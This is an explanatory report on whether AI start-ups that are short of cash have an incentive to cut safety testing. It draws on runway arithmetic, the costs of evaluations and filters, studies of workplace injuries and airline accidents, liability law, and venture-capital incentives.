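# Cash-strapped AI start-ups and the incentive to cut safety corners

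## What it means for an AI developer to be short of money

AI developers train the models behind chatbots, image generators and coding tools. Many spend more than they earn because they pay for chips, electricity and scarce researchers long before customers pay them, and investors cover the difference. A few can raise tens of billions of dollars when they need to. Others have enough cash for a year or less, which gives them a reason to spend less on work that brings in no revenue, such as finding out whether a model is dangerous and keeping people from misusing it.

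### Runway and burn rate

A company's burn rate is the amount by which its spending exceeds its income each month. Its runway is the number of months it can keep operating, which is its cash on hand divided by its burn rate. *Cash runway*, a glossary entry from Canada's development bank, BDC, gives the same formula. In a presentation for founders by the venture capital firm Sequoia, Gupta and Huang (2022) give the example of a company with $10 million in the bank and a burn rate of $500,000 a month, which has a runway of 20 months. They add that a careful founder subtracts debt from the cash first.

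A hypothetical model developer has $60 million in cash, spends $7 million a month and takes in $2 million a month in sales. Its burn is $5 million a month, so its runway is 12 months. If it owes a lender $10 million, the stricter count, which subtracts debt from cash, gives 10 months. A $15 million training run paid out of cash would shorten the runway by another three months. An extra $1 million of monthly sales would have extended the original 12 months to 15. The formula assumes a steady burn, but a model developer's burn is uneven because training runs come in bursts.

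### How the money arrives

Venture capital firms buy shares in young companies in the hope that a few will grow enormously. They invest in rounds, such as seed, Series A and Series B, each at a negotiated price that implies a valuation for the whole company. Between rounds, the start-up lives on the money it last raised. According to Carta's *Time Between Startup Rounds Is Finally Trending Down*, which draws on Carta's share records for American start-ups, the standard advice is to expect a new round every 18 to 24 months, and the median gap between seed and Series A was 1.9 years at the end of 2025. A start-up that raises just enough for a 24-month cycle will have less than a year of runway for half of that time. This is normal and doesn't indicate distress if the next round is likely to come.

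To raise that round, the company has to persuade investors that their money will buy growth. CRV's *Startup Runway*, a guide from another venture firm, says its partners consider burn and runway alongside the "burn multiple", which is net burn divided by the annual subscription revenue the company has added. A start-up that burned $20 million to add $10 million has a multiple of 2, and lower is better. CRV also uses the investor Paul Graham's test of whether a start-up is "default alive", meaning that it would become profitable before its cash ran out if its costs held steady and its sales kept growing at their recent rate. Safety work counts as spending in all these measures and adds revenue only where customers ask for it.

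If a start-up fails to persuade new investors, its existing backers may put in a smaller sum to keep it going (a bridge round). Investors may also buy in at a lower valuation than last time (a down round), which shrinks the stakes of founders and staff. Otherwise, the start-up may sell itself to a larger company or close. How often start-ups end up in this position depends heavily on the year. In early 2023, at least 40% of Series A and B investments were bridge rounds, and nearly 20% of full rounds were down rounds, according to Carta data reported by CFO Brew (2023). The share of down rounds peaked at 22% in 2023 and had fallen below 12% by the first quarter of 2026, according to Carta's *State of Private Markets*.

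The recovery favours AI companies, though not all of them. *State of Private Markets* (Walker, 2026) put the median valuation of AI start-ups in 2025 at 38% above that of other start-ups at Series A, and 193% above at Series E and later. Five months later, *Rising Valuations but Fewer Startup Rounds in 2026* (Walker, 2026) found record early-stage valuations but fewer completed rounds, with more money going to fewer companies. A start-up outside the favoured group can run out of money during a boom. Bonenkamp (2026), a blogger on start-ups, cites a count by the research firm CB Insights in which 70% of 431 failed venture-backed companies had run out of capital. The figure is second-hand and is weak evidence about causes, since most start-ups end by running out of money, whatever went wrong before.

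### Big losses, small firms and empty accounts

A company can make a large loss without being short of money. OpenAI took in about $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and made an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн*, which relays reporting by CNBC. It had raised $122 billion in March. That money would cover losses at this rate for more than two and a half years, although an operating loss is only a rough estimate of the cash used.

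A company can report a large loss without being short of cash. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, reported that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had a net loss of $80.7 billion, according to the prospectus it filed before selling shares to the public. The loss came largely from a rise in the value of bonds that convert into Anthropic's shares, which used no cash, as Khaleej Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing shows explosive growth, risks and staggering costs* (2026) explained. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentator's close reading of the same document, reports $131 billion on hand and a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion for the half-year. A company with positive cash flow is not using up its reserves, so it has no date by which it will run out of money.

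Elon Musk's xAI belongs with these two. It raised $20 billion and then merged with his rocket company SpaceX, according to Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026), so it can now draw on a much larger parent's resources.

A developer is cash-strapped only if it has both a short runway and no assured source of new money. A company with eight months of cash left is in a comfortable position if a rich backer has signed a commitment to fund it, but it faces an emergency if no investors are interested.

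Small but solvent firms are easy to mistake for cash-strapped ones. A company with 20 employees might adapt existing models for one trade, cover its costs from sales and need no investor. It may still do very little safety work, because it has no specialists or sees no danger in its product. A gap in safety between small and large developers is therefore not enough alone to show that financial distress caused it.

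A developer can become short of money, or stop being short of it, within months, because investors can change their minds faster than a bank balance changes. OpenAI sought up to $30 billion in the autumn of 2026 and had closed on $11 billion by early November. *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says* (2026) links this to investor sentiment cooling over a single month. Khaleej Times reported that some investors cut their estimate of Anthropic's value from about $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion in roughly a week. Companies of that size can absorb such a shock, but a start-up still negotiating its next round may not survive one. Money can also arrive suddenly. The Chinese developer DeepSeek was close to a $12 billion round in October 2026, according to Nairametrics.

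Four companies have enough of a public record to test the effect of a cash shortage: Stability AI, the London firm behind the image generator Stable Diffusion; Character.AI, an American maker of chatbot companions; and the Chinese language-model developers Z.ai and MiniMax. Whether each was ever short of cash has to be judged from its accounts. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are the well-funded comparison.

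### The frontier and open-weight models

The importance of a neglected safety test depends on what the model can do. The frontier is the capability of the best general-purpose models at a given date, so a model at the frontier last year may be well behind it now. A follower is a developer whose models reach a given level of capability after the leaders' models do.

A developer's spending on safeguards also depends on who holds the model. Most leading developers keep their models on their own servers and sell access. Anyone can download, run and alter an open-weight model's trained parameters, or weights, which are the numbers that determine how it responds. Its developer cannot filter or monitor use on other people's machines, and cannot recall the copies. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by more than 100 experts, concludes that this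 makes misuse harder to prevent and to trace. Releasing the weights also means that a developer with little cash no longer has to pay for the safeguards that come with running a service.

### What safety work costs

Safety work has six main parts. Dangerous-capability tests measure whether a model can help with threats such as cyberattacks or biological weapons. In adversarial testing, or red-teaming, people or programs try to provoke harmful behaviour. Developers also train models against such behaviour, filter inputs and outputs, monitor use for signs of abuse, and protect the weights from theft. Bengio and colleagues describe most of these practices but don't price them, so the division below is an inference from how the work is done.

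| Part of safety work | Roughly fixed | Grows with the model | Grows with users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous-capability tests | Designing tests, hiring specialists | Computing for each run, more for larger models and longer tasks | No |
| Adversarial testing | Testers' pay | Somewhat, as the model gains skills and tools | Little |
| Training against harmful behaviour | Collecting examples and ratings | Computing for each round of training | No |
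| Filters | Building and tuning them | Somewhat | Computing on every message |
| Monitoring | Software and rules for closing accounts | Little | Computing, and staff to review suspicious cases |
| Protection of weights | Security staff, access controls | Somewhat, as a better model attracts better thieves | Somewhat, as more servers hold a copy |

Tests have the best-documented costs. Standard ones can be cheap. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) gives a median cost of about $800 to run one AI agent (a model that carries out multi-step tasks with software tools) through eight common benchmarks. Harder tests cost more. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) gives a cost of about $9,500 for a full run of PaperBench, in which an agent tries to reproduce 20 research papers. A single run is a noisy measurement, and eight runs cost more than $75,000.

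Those benchmarks measure general ability. Tests for danger can also require expensive materials. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, told Axios (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, 2026) that a client wanted a test built on unpublished software flaws, and that one such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000. Saving money on computing power is risky too, because it can hide what a model is able to do. *More compute, more capability*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, shows that agents solve harder tasks when testers let them use more computing power, so a developer that sets a low cap may conclude that a dangerous model is harmless.

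Filters, by contrast, add a cost to every message. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which describes a filter system for Anthropic's Claude, reports that the system adds 23.7% to the cost of running the model. At that rate, a developer that spends $1 million a month to serve its customers would pay $237,000 more, and twice as much if its traffic doubled. The successor system runs a very light check on all exchanges and backs it with a heavier second stage. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports a computing overhead of 3.5% for it, but measures this relative to the previous system, so the two percentages are not directly comparable. They do suggest that research can lower the cost per message, but research is itself a fixed cost, which a company with hundreds of millions of users recovers far more easily than a small one.

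Fixed costs take up a larger share of a small firm's revenue. Suppose a basic programme of tests and security costs $3 million a year. That is an eighth of annual revenue for the invented developer with $2 million of monthly sales, but less than 0.01% for OpenAI at its third-quarter pace. OpenAI would spend more on its programme, but it would not need to spend a thousand times as much to answer the same questions about an equally capable model.

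*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that regulation aimed only at the models trained with the most computing power would cost their developers a small fraction of what they already spend. This is plausible for a company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars training a model. Hugging Face likewise says that evaluation costs very little compared with frontier training, but warns that a laboratory able to adapt a small existing model may be unable to afford the benchmarks that the field takes seriously. So the burden is heaviest for developers that build cheaply on someone else's model. They can reduce it by using public tests and shared results, but will learn little from either about the changes they made themselves.

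### The claim to be tested

The case for worrying about cash-strapped developers has three steps. First, a shortage of money leads a firm to do less safety work. Second, the firm still builds a model capable enough to do serious harm, for instance by helping an attacker break into a hospital's computers. Third, the model causes harm that the missing safety work would have prevented.

The argument that a shortage of money makes AI development more dangerous fails if poor developers are no more careless than rich ones. They may not be, since Bengio and colleagues point out that any company that delays a release for more testing risks losing customers to a less cautious rival, and rich companies face this pressure too. The argument also fails if a firm short of money cannot build a sufficiently dangerous model, or if a richer company already sells the same capability with safeguards that are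 no better. To separate the effect of money from that of size, one would want to compare developers of similar size with different runways, or follow a single developer as its cash runs down.

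## How a shortage of cash cuts safety work

A company running out of cash has to choose which bills to pay and which projects to stop. Wages and computing bills fall due on fixed dates, and a supplier will cut off a customer that doesn't pay. But the company owes nothing for a safety test it decides not to run. Economists say a firm faces a financing constraint when it cannot get enough money, from sales or investors, to pay for everything worth doing.

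### Bills now, benefits later

*Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety* (Cohn and Wardlaw, 2016) gives two reasons why safety is an easy investment to cut. Its benefits arrive slowly, through fewer stoppages, fewer lawsuits and less need to pay workers extra for danger. They are also hard to measure, because serious accidents are rare. If a factory goes five years without an explosion, its managers can't prove to investors that the training budget prevented one. Safety managers repeatedly told Cohn and Wardlaw that tight budgets were an obstacle, and most companies don't track what they spend on safety.

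A firm short of cash may therefore drop safety work that would have paid for itself. Suppose a developer can spend $1 million on adversarial testing now and expects this to save it $1.5 million in legal costs and lost customers three years later. If it can raise money at 10% a year, that saving is worth about $1.13 million today, so the testing is a good investment. A struggling firm may have to promise investors 40% a year. At that rate the same saving is worth only about $550,000, and the firm is better off financially if it skips the tests. Its managers may care about safety as much as those at other firms, but raising money is too expensive for them to wait three years for the benefit.

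### The cost of a two-month delay

For some safety work, the delay costs more than the fees, because a developer keeps paying its staff while a finished model waits for its tests. For the hypothetical developer with $60 million in cash and a burn of $5 million a month, two months of extra testing use up $10 million, or one sixth of its cash. A firm with $6 billion and a burn of $100 million a month spends $200 million over the same two months, which is twenty times as much money but only one thirtieth of its cash.

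The share is the delay divided by the runway, which is two months out of 12 for the small firm and two out of 60 for the large one. It rises quickly as the money runs down, and with four months of cash left, the same tests would take half of what remains. A firm's size does not affect the share, so a company with $600 million that burns $150 million a month is as exposed as a start-up with $20 million that burns $5 million.

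The sum overstates the cost in one way, since either firm would have paid most of those bills whether or not it released the model. The delay changes when the model starts to attract customers and investors. Suppose a start-up needs six months after a release to raise its next round. If it releases with 12 months of cash, it has six months to spare, and a two-month delay reduces that to four. If it had only eight months of cash, the same delay would leave it no time to spare, and any further delay in fundraising could close the company. A developer can shorten the delay by testing during training, but it can't test the finished version until that version exists.

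### Debt, cash and injuries at work

Other industries offer decades of data on whether firms behave this way. Cohn and Wardlaw matched injury records that American employers reported to the Bureau of Labor Statistics between 2002 and 2009 with the accounts of 2,251 parent companies. Their main comparison follows each workplace over time (using establishment fixed effects), so that lasting differences in danger between workplaces don't distort the result. When a company's debt was higher by one standard deviation, or 22% of its assets, its injury rate the following year was higher by 5.6% of the average. For injuries that kept someone off work for at least a day, the difference was 6.5%.

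Past debt predicted injuries but future debt didn't, which makes it less likely that the injuries caused the debt. The link was also stronger in industries that rely heavily on machinery and buildings, where there is more safety equipment to neglect.

The results for cash were weaker. Companies with more cash, or more coming in, had fewer injuries, but the relation disappeared when Cohn and Wardlaw compared each workplace with its own record in other years. Companies with plenty of cash may be better managed, which could explain both their finances and their fewer injuries. This makes the findings harder to apply to AI start-ups, which depend more on investors' cash than on debt.

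To better separate cause from correlation, Cohn and Wardlaw studied three events that changed companies' cash flow for reasons unrelated to safety. For each event, they paired workplaces whose owners gained or lost money with similar workplaces whose owners did not, and compared the changes in their injury rates.

| Event | Who gained or lost cash | Implied effect of a one-standard-deviation change in cash flow | Main weakness |
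|---|---|---|---|
| Tax holiday of 2004 | Companies with foreign profits, which they could bring home at a tax rate of 5.25% instead of 35% | 8.7% fewer injuries with more cash | Loses statistical significance in one of two models when the pairs come from the same industry |
| Credit crisis of 2007–08 | Companies with a lot of debt to repay within a year | 11.9% more injuries with less cash | The paired workplaces differed, and their injury rates were already on different paths |
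| Oil price swings, 2002–09 | Workplaces outside the oil business whose owners also produced oil | 8.4% fewer injuries with more cash | Only 150 affected workplaces, from 19 companies |

Each of these tests is open to doubt, but they are more persuasive together, since the three events affected largely different companies and a hidden cause would have had to push injuries the same way each time. The direction of the effect is more reliable than the percentages, because Cohn and Wardlaw had to estimate how much cash each company gained or lost. They ask readers to treat the percentages with caution.

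An earlier study, *Debt, Operating Margin, and Investment In Workplace Safety* (Filer and Golbe, 2003), found nearly the opposite for debt. In government inspection records from 13 large American industries between 1972 and 1987, firms with more debt had safer workplaces, possibly because debt forces managers to run the firm more carefully. Cohn and Wardlaw reply that the study used a small sample, didn't compare each workplace with itself over time, and counted broken rules rather than injured people. A firm can cut back on training or supervision without breaking a rule that an inspector would notice.

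The disagreement is narrower than it looks, because Filer and Golbe found that debt benefited safety only among firms with low operating margins, which kept little of each dollar of sales after running costs. Among the firms with the very lowest margins, those that earned a little more were safer, which is what we would expect if trouble raising money limited spending on safety. Lenders can also affect safety. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023), a working paper, studies companies that broke the terms of their loans, which gives lenders more say over how the business is run. It concludes that lenders' pressure to cut costs made working conditions worse.

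### Airlines

Airlines are a closer parallel to AI developers in one respect, because an accident harms customers as well as staff. *Profitability and Product Quality* (Rose, 1990) studied 35 large American carriers between 1957 and 1986. It compared each airline's operating margin in one year with its accidents in the next, controlling for flight length, the airline's experience and the harsh conditions in Alaska. A margin 7.6 percentage points (one standard deviation) higher was associated with 7.4% fewer accidents. At the accident rates of the early 1980s, that would be a fall from 3.42 to 3.17 per million departures.

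This main estimate is only borderline statistically significant. It became larger and more precise when Rose compared each airline with its own average, a test that Cohn and Wardlaw's cash results failed. So bad management can't be the whole explanation, unless an airline's managers got worse in the same years as its profits did.

The effect was concentrated in the smaller carriers. Accidents are too rare to confirm this, so Rose also looked at incidents, which are hazardous events short of an accident. Between 1981 and 1986, each extra percentage point of margin at a small carrier was associated with 4 to 8% fewer reported incidents. Large carriers reported slightly more incidents when their profits rose. These data are less reliable because airlines decide what to report, though Rose thought that under-reporting by weak carriers would hide the effect rather than create it. She suggests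 that small and large carriers may have differed because regulators watched large airlines more closely, or because large airlines could raise money more easily. Either would give a small carrier more reason, or more freedom, to let its safety spending rise and fall with its profits.

Financial trouble also worsens the parts of an airline's service that passengers notice at once. *How Do Firm Financial Conditions Affect Product Quality and Pricing?* (Phillips and Sertsios, 2013) treats an airline's choice of quality as a trade-off between cash today and revenue later. According to Cohn and Wardlaw's account, airlines in financial distress lost more baggage and landed late more often. Late flights don't endanger anyone, but if a distressed airline will let punctuality slip even though that drives customers away within months, it has even less reason to protect safety spending, whose benefit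 may never be visible.

### Firms that are close to a target

Companies that aren't short of cash can face this pressure too. *Earnings expectations and employee safety* (Caskey and Ozel, 2017) examined listed American companies whose profits met or only just beat stock market analysts' forecasts. Managers of such companies have often strained to meet the forecast, because a narrow miss can send the share price down sharply. About one worker in 24 was injured each year at these companies, compared with one in 27 at companies that missed their forecasts or beat them comfortably, according to OHS Insider's *New Study Finds Efforts to Meet Financial Benchmarks May Undermine Safety*. After allowing for other differences, Caskey and Ozel found a gap of between 5 and 15%.

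They traced it to companies close to their target cutting spending that could wait, probably including training and supervision, and working their employees harder. Their summary, *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2017), adds that the link was weaker in industries with strong unions, in states where an injury raised an employer's insurance costs by more, and at companies with large government contracts, which a poor safety record can put at risk. Managers seem to have protected safety better where neglecting it had consequences they could see.

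Companies that missed their forecasts had fewer injuries than those that barely met them, which suggests that less money doesn't always mean less safety. Madsen's later study of 133 American airlines between 1990 and 2007 found a similar pattern, according to a summary by Brigham Young University. Airlines were safest when their results were either much better or much worse than in the recent past. The risk was highest when an airline was close to its profit goal and a small saving could decide whether it got there.

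A start-up's equivalent of an earnings forecast is the growth figure or product launch that will persuade investors to put in more money. If the pattern holds for AI developers, the riskiest time is just before a funding round that a company might barely manage to close. A firm that has given up on raising more money has less to gain from rushing. This is an inference from listed companies and airlines, and no one has tested it on start-ups.

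### What happens in a boom

Mining provides the strongest evidence against a simple link between money and safety. Charles, Johnson and colleagues (2025), in *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety*, point out that good times bring in cash that a mine could spend on safer equipment. But good times also raise the opportunity cost of safety work, which is the value of the metal the mine could have dug up in that time.

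Their model has a mine choose its output *q* and its safety equipment *E* to maximise

*pq* − *κA* − *RE*

Here *p* is the price of the metal, *A* is the number of accidents, *κ* is what each accident costs the company, and *R* is the cost of financing a unit of equipment. Accidents rise with output and fall with equipment and training, and training takes time away from production. When the metal's price rises, the mine produces more by digging in riskier places, and it trains less. Both changes cause accidents. The higher price also improves the company's finances, which lowers *R*, so the company buys more equipment and prevents some accidents. In the model, either effect could be larger. But extra cash without a higher price for the mine's own metal can only reduce accidents in the model, because only *R* changes.

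Charles and colleagues tested this on American metal mines between 1983 and 2015, using the prices of 16 metals that trade on world markets. No single mine can move those prices, so a change in price works almost like an experiment. After a 1% rise in the price of its metal, a mine had 0.15% more injuries per full-time worker in the next quarter, and inspectors found 0.13% more violations of safety rules. Newly hired workers accounted for part of the increase in injuries, but injuries also rose among workers who had been at the mine for more than six months.

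To separate the effect of cash, Charles and colleagues looked at companies that owned mines producing different metals. If the price of silver goes up, a company with a silver mine and a gold mine has more cash for both, but an hour of work at the gold mine is worth no more than before. A 1% rise in the prices earned by a mine's sister mines was associated with 0.021% fewer injuries. As a check, they repeated the test with a metal that the company didn't produce, and found no effect. The cash effect can't be compared with the much larger figure for the boom effect, because nobody knows how much of the money reached the other mine.

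Booms also raised injuries about twice as much at mines that belonged to a larger group (0.164% for each 1% rise in price) as at mines that stood alone (0.074%). Charles and colleagues attribute this to stand-alone mines being short of cash more often, so that a boom relieves them more and this offsets part of the harm. The difference is on the edge of statistical significance.

These results are consistent with those of Cohn and Wardlaw, who studied changes in cash that did not affect the value of a workplace's own output. A shortage of cash and a booming market both make firms less safe, though in the mines the boom had the larger effect.

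Demand for AI has been booming, so delaying a release is expensive even for rich developers. Suppose a new model would increase a developer's sales by 5%. At OpenAI's pace of about $10 billion a quarter, a two-month delay would cost about $330 million in sales, which is probably more than the tests cost. The same delay would cost the hypothetical developer with sales of $2 million a month $200,000, far less than the $3 million a year needed for even the basic safety programme.

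Money therefore removes only one of the two pressures. A rich developer can hire specialists, buy computing power and run many tests at the same time, but it still has a strong reason to release on schedule, which may be why well-funded developers have also shortened their testing. A shortage of cash should mainly reduce the number of safety staff and tests, while a boom should reduce the time available for their work. A start-up with fast-growing sales but little cash faces both pressures.

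### When the victims are outsiders

In most of these studies, the injured people worked for the company, so it had a financial reason to protect them. Dangerous firms have to pay higher wages and insurance bills, and they lose working time. Cohn and Wardlaw estimate that each additional injury cost a company about $99,000, although this figure depends on a series of assumptions. They also found that a company's market value was 6.1% lower when its injury rate was one standard deviation higher.

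Even so, safety may not benefit an organisation. In *The Tension Between Worker Safety and Organization Survival*, Pagell and colleagues followed more than 100,000 organisations in Oregon over 25 years. Those with safe workplaces were less likely to survive, and survived for a shorter time. The organisations with the best prospects gained the most from being unsafe. According to Fisher College of Business' *Worker safety negatively relates to organizational survival, study finds*, an organisation counted as a survivor if it kept operating, even under a new owner, so takeovers don't account for the result.

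If safety spending eventually pays for itself, only firms too short of cash to wait for the return will skip it, and more cash should fix the problem. If it doesn't, rich firms also have a reason to skip it, and more cash will help only where managers want to be safe for some other reason. Cohn and Wardlaw's estimate of market value supports the first view, and the Oregon study supports the second. Neither is conclusive. A company's value and its injury rate may both reflect the quality of its managers, and an association between safety and failure doesn't show that the cost of safety caused the failures.

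AI developers have even less to gain from preventing harm. If someone uses a model to break into a hospital's computers, the patients don't work for the developer, so they can't ask it for higher wages, and they aren't its customers, so they can't take their business elsewhere as a frightened airline passenger can. They can sue, but only if they can trace the attack to the model and show that the developer was at fault. Texas oil drillers would be a closer parallel, because their pollution can harm people who neither work for them nor buy from them.

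Safety work that protects only outsiders brings in no money, so it should be among the first things a struggling firm cuts. But a profit-minded firm would do little of that work even in good years, so it would have little to cut. The size of the effect therefore depends on how much voluntary safety work a developer does when it has money to spare.

*Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model*, an essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes a developer's "safety budget" as how much usefulness the developer will give up to make its systems safer. If each further step of progress is worth less to a developer than the last, a stronger developer should be willing to give up more progress for safety. The essay adds that this effect is weaker than one might expect, because advances spread quickly between AI companies. By the same logic, a developer that needs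 its next release to survive puts a very high value on each month of progress, so its safety budget is small even if its staff sincerely care about safety.

That reasoning assumes that the developer picks the measures that improve safety most for the money. The essay warns that many developers will instead choose whatever satisfies regulators, critics or their own employees. A firm short of cash would then keep the safety work that someone is checking and drop the rest, much as the companies Caskey and Ozel studied took more care where unions or government buyers were watching. An AI start-up making cuts would probably keep the filters that stop a chatbot from insulting a client's customers, because the client would notice if they were gone. It would be more likely to cut tests of whether the model can help with a biological weapon, since few buyers ask for the results.

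These studies are a better guide to the direction of the effect in AI start-ups than to its size. They mostly cover large, established companies, and they found that injuries or accidents changed by roughly 5 to 12% when debt, profit or cash flow changed by one standard deviation. A start-up with four months of cash is in far worse trouble than that, and Rose's finding about small airlines suggests that the effect may be stronger in small firms. The studies also count fairly common harms, such as sprains, cuts and damaged aircraft. An AI developer that drops its tests for dangerous capabilities may cause no harm for years and then cause a single very large one, and we can't estimate from injury statistics how much dropping the tests raises the chance of such a harm.

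## Why limited liability and venture funding reward risk

Courts can order a developer to pay for the harm its model does, which should give even a company that doesn't care about safety a reason to test it. But a company can pay only what it owns, and under limited liability its shareholders can lose no more than they invested. A company with little money therefore has little to lose from a very large accident.

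### The judgment-proof problem

A company is judgment-proof if it could cause more harm than its assets would pay for. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, showed how this weakens the incentive to be careful. Someone with $30,000 who might cause an accident costing $100,000 will treat it like an accident costing $30,000, because either would take everything they have.

Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, puts the idea into a formula. Let *x* be what a firm spends on precaution, *p*(*x*) the chance of harm, which falls as *x* rises, *H* the size of the harm and *A* the firm's assets. The best level of precaution for everyone, victims included, minimises

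*x* + *p*(*x*) · *H*

A firm that must pay for any harm it causes, whether or not it was careless (strict liability), minimises

*x* + *p*(*x*) · min(*H*, *A*)

where min(*H*, *A*) is the smaller of the two amounts. If the firm could pay for the whole harm, the two expressions are the same and it takes the right amount of care. If it couldn't, it stops spending once another dollar of precaution would save less than a dollar of its own money, even if that dollar would save other people much more. The poorer the firm, the sooner it stops.

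Suppose two developers are considering a $300,000 test that would cut the chance of a $100 million harm from 2% to 1%. The test reduces the expected harm by $1 million, so it is well worth the price. A developer with $500 million in assets would have to pay for the whole harm. The test cuts its expected liability by $1 million, so it runs the test. A developer with $5 million in assets can't lose more than that. The test cuts its expected liability by only $50,000, so it skips the test.

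The test pays for itself only if a developer has more than $30 million. The hypothetical developer with $60 million in cash, burning $5 million a month, would be down to $30 million after six months. From then on, skipping the test would be cheaper, although the model would be no less dangerous than before.

If the harm could reach $100 billion, the same test would reduce the expected harm by $1 billion. The test would be worth $5 million to the richer developer, or 1% of everything it owns, and still $50,000 to the poorer one. The richer developer would run this test but refuse one that cost $6 million, and both would spend far less than the danger justifies. Almost every company is judgment-proof against a harm this large. Anthropic, with $131 billion on hand, could pay for only one such accident.

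Some start-ups have more to lose than their cash. Investors may value a company with $5 million in the bank at $200 million, and its owners would lose that value too if an accident closed it. Shavell notes that firms take more care when their future gains would also go towards paying victims. But a start-up's valuation depends on investors' hopes and can collapse when they lose interest. The incentive to be careful is therefore weakest in a cash-strapped developer that has no next funding round to protect.

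The incentive to test also depends on the legal rule. Under a negligence rule, a firm pays only if it took less care than a court considers reasonable. If running the test counts as reasonable care, a developer that runs it escapes liability, so the test saves it 2% of its assets instead of 1% and is worth running for any developer with more than $15 million. Shavell shows that negligence generally gives poorer firms a stronger incentive to take care than strict liability does. The developer with $5 million would still skip the test, though, and the rule works only if courts know which tests a careful developer would have run.

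Having few assets can also lead a firm to enter a business it should stay out of. Suppose a release would earn $600,000 in profit before testing and liability costs, but would cause $1 million of expected harm even with the test. Nobody should release that model. The developer with $500 million wouldn't, because the test and the expected liability would cost it $1.3 million. The developer with $5 million would release it untested, because its expected liability is only $100,000. Shavell gives the example of an electricity company with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses.

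### Owners near insolvency

A firm with heavy debts has a further reason to take risks. Its owners receive whatever is left after the firm pays its debts, and nothing if the debts exceed the assets. Their shares therefore resemble a stock option, the right to buy a share at a fixed price. The option's holder gains if the share rises above that price and can lose only what they paid for the option, however far the share falls.

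Suppose a company has $10 million and owes lenders $10 million. If it closes today, the lenders get all their money back and the owners get nothing. It could instead launch a product that has a 20% chance of making the company worth $30 million and an 80% chance of leaving it with $2 million. The average result is $7.6 million, so this is a bad bet for the company as a whole. But the owners would keep $20 million if the product succeeded and be no worse off if it failed, so they gain $4 million on average. The lenders would get $3.6 million on average instead of $10 million.

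AI start-ups tend to rely on investors' money rather than loans, so the loss from an accident is more likely to fall on its victims. Lenders can protect themselves by charging more interest or attaching conditions to a loan, but victims can't. Lenders may even be paid before victims are. Boomhower points out in *Online Appendix for “Drilling Like There’s No Tomorrow”* that a firm could pledge all its assets to lenders and leave nothing for the people it harms. Texas prevents this in its oilfields by giving the state's claim for environmental costs priority over secured loans.

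A struggling developer's gamble becomes dangerous when the quickest way to a large gain is to release a powerful model before anyone has tested it. A developer that bets its last $10 million on accounting software risks only money.

Madsen found that airlines in the worst financial trouble were among the safest, which fits this theory badly. One possible reason is that skimping on maintenance saves an airline a little money but can't make it a great success. A hit product can rescue a start-up, so start-ups may be more tempted to gamble.

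### Investors who need a few large winners

Venture capital firms invest in many start-ups and expect most of them to disappoint. In *Risk-Seeking Governance*, Broughman and Wansley (2023) argue that this leads the firms to push founders towards risky strategies. A fund's success depends on one or two companies that grow at least tenfold. The best funds have a higher share of failures than ordinary funds, but they also own one or two companies that grow thirtyfold or more.

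A founder, by contrast, has most of their savings and career tied up in one company. Suppose investors paid $50 million for half of a start-up, and a larger company now offers $60 million for all of it. If the founder refuses, there is a 20% chance that the start-up will become worth $600 million and an 80% chance that it will become worthless. With ordinary shares, the founder could take $30 million now or gamble on a 20% chance of $300 million. Many people would take the $30 million.

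But venture investors usually hold preferred stock, which lets them recover their original $50 million from a sale before anyone else is paid. The founder would then get only $10 million from the sale, so the gamble looks much better to the founder. The investors would get $50 million from the sale and $60 million on average from the gamble, and they have other companies to fall back on if it fails. Broughman and Wansley write that preferred stock makes the founder's shares work like an option.

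They describe the rest of the arrangement as an unwritten bargain. Founders agree to pursue rapid growth, and in return investors let them sell some of their shares early, keep them in their jobs during bad periods and arrange a soft landing if the company fails. Everyone outside the deal bears some of the risk.

The same reasoning can lead a fund to reject a worthwhile safety test. Suppose a developer has a 4% chance of earning the fund $1 billion, so the fund's stake is worth $40 million on average. A two-month delay for testing would let a rival get ahead and reduce that chance to 3.5%, which costs the fund $5 million. If the tests removed a 1% chance of an accident that would destroy the company, they would save the fund $400,000. This calculation leaves out harm to the public. The fund might support testing if the delay reduced its expected return by less.

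Under an older theory, which Broughman and Wansley call the monitor model, investors supervise start-ups by paying out money in stages, sitting on the board and replacing founders who perform badly. There is evidence for this. One study that Broughman and Wansley cite found that companies with venture funding were more than twice as likely to replace their chief executive, and another found that replacing founders improved performance.

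Broughman and Wansley reply that investors now supervise founders less. The share of venture-backed companies that went public with extra votes for some shareholders rose from under 10% in the 1990s and 2000s to about 30% more recently. They also point to scandals at Uber, WeWork and the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, where investors failed to restrain the founders. Competition between investors for the most promising founders could also explain some of this. In a shorter account of the theory, Broughman and Wansley (2023) say that investors "skip monitoring, indulge self-dealing, and push managers to take risks".

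A formal model and a series of examples make a good case that venture funding encourages commercial risk, but commercial risk isn't the same as danger to the public. The monitor model doesn't show whether venture funding increases that danger either, because investors monitor founders to protect their own money. Even an attentive board could approve a release that was profitable for the company but dangerous for everyone else.

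Some incentives discourage risk. A founder whose model caused a disaster might never raise money again, although founders would fear this less if they expected to do well even after their company failed. A scandal shortly before a funding round could also end the company, so a start-up that needs money soon has a reason to avoid visible failures.

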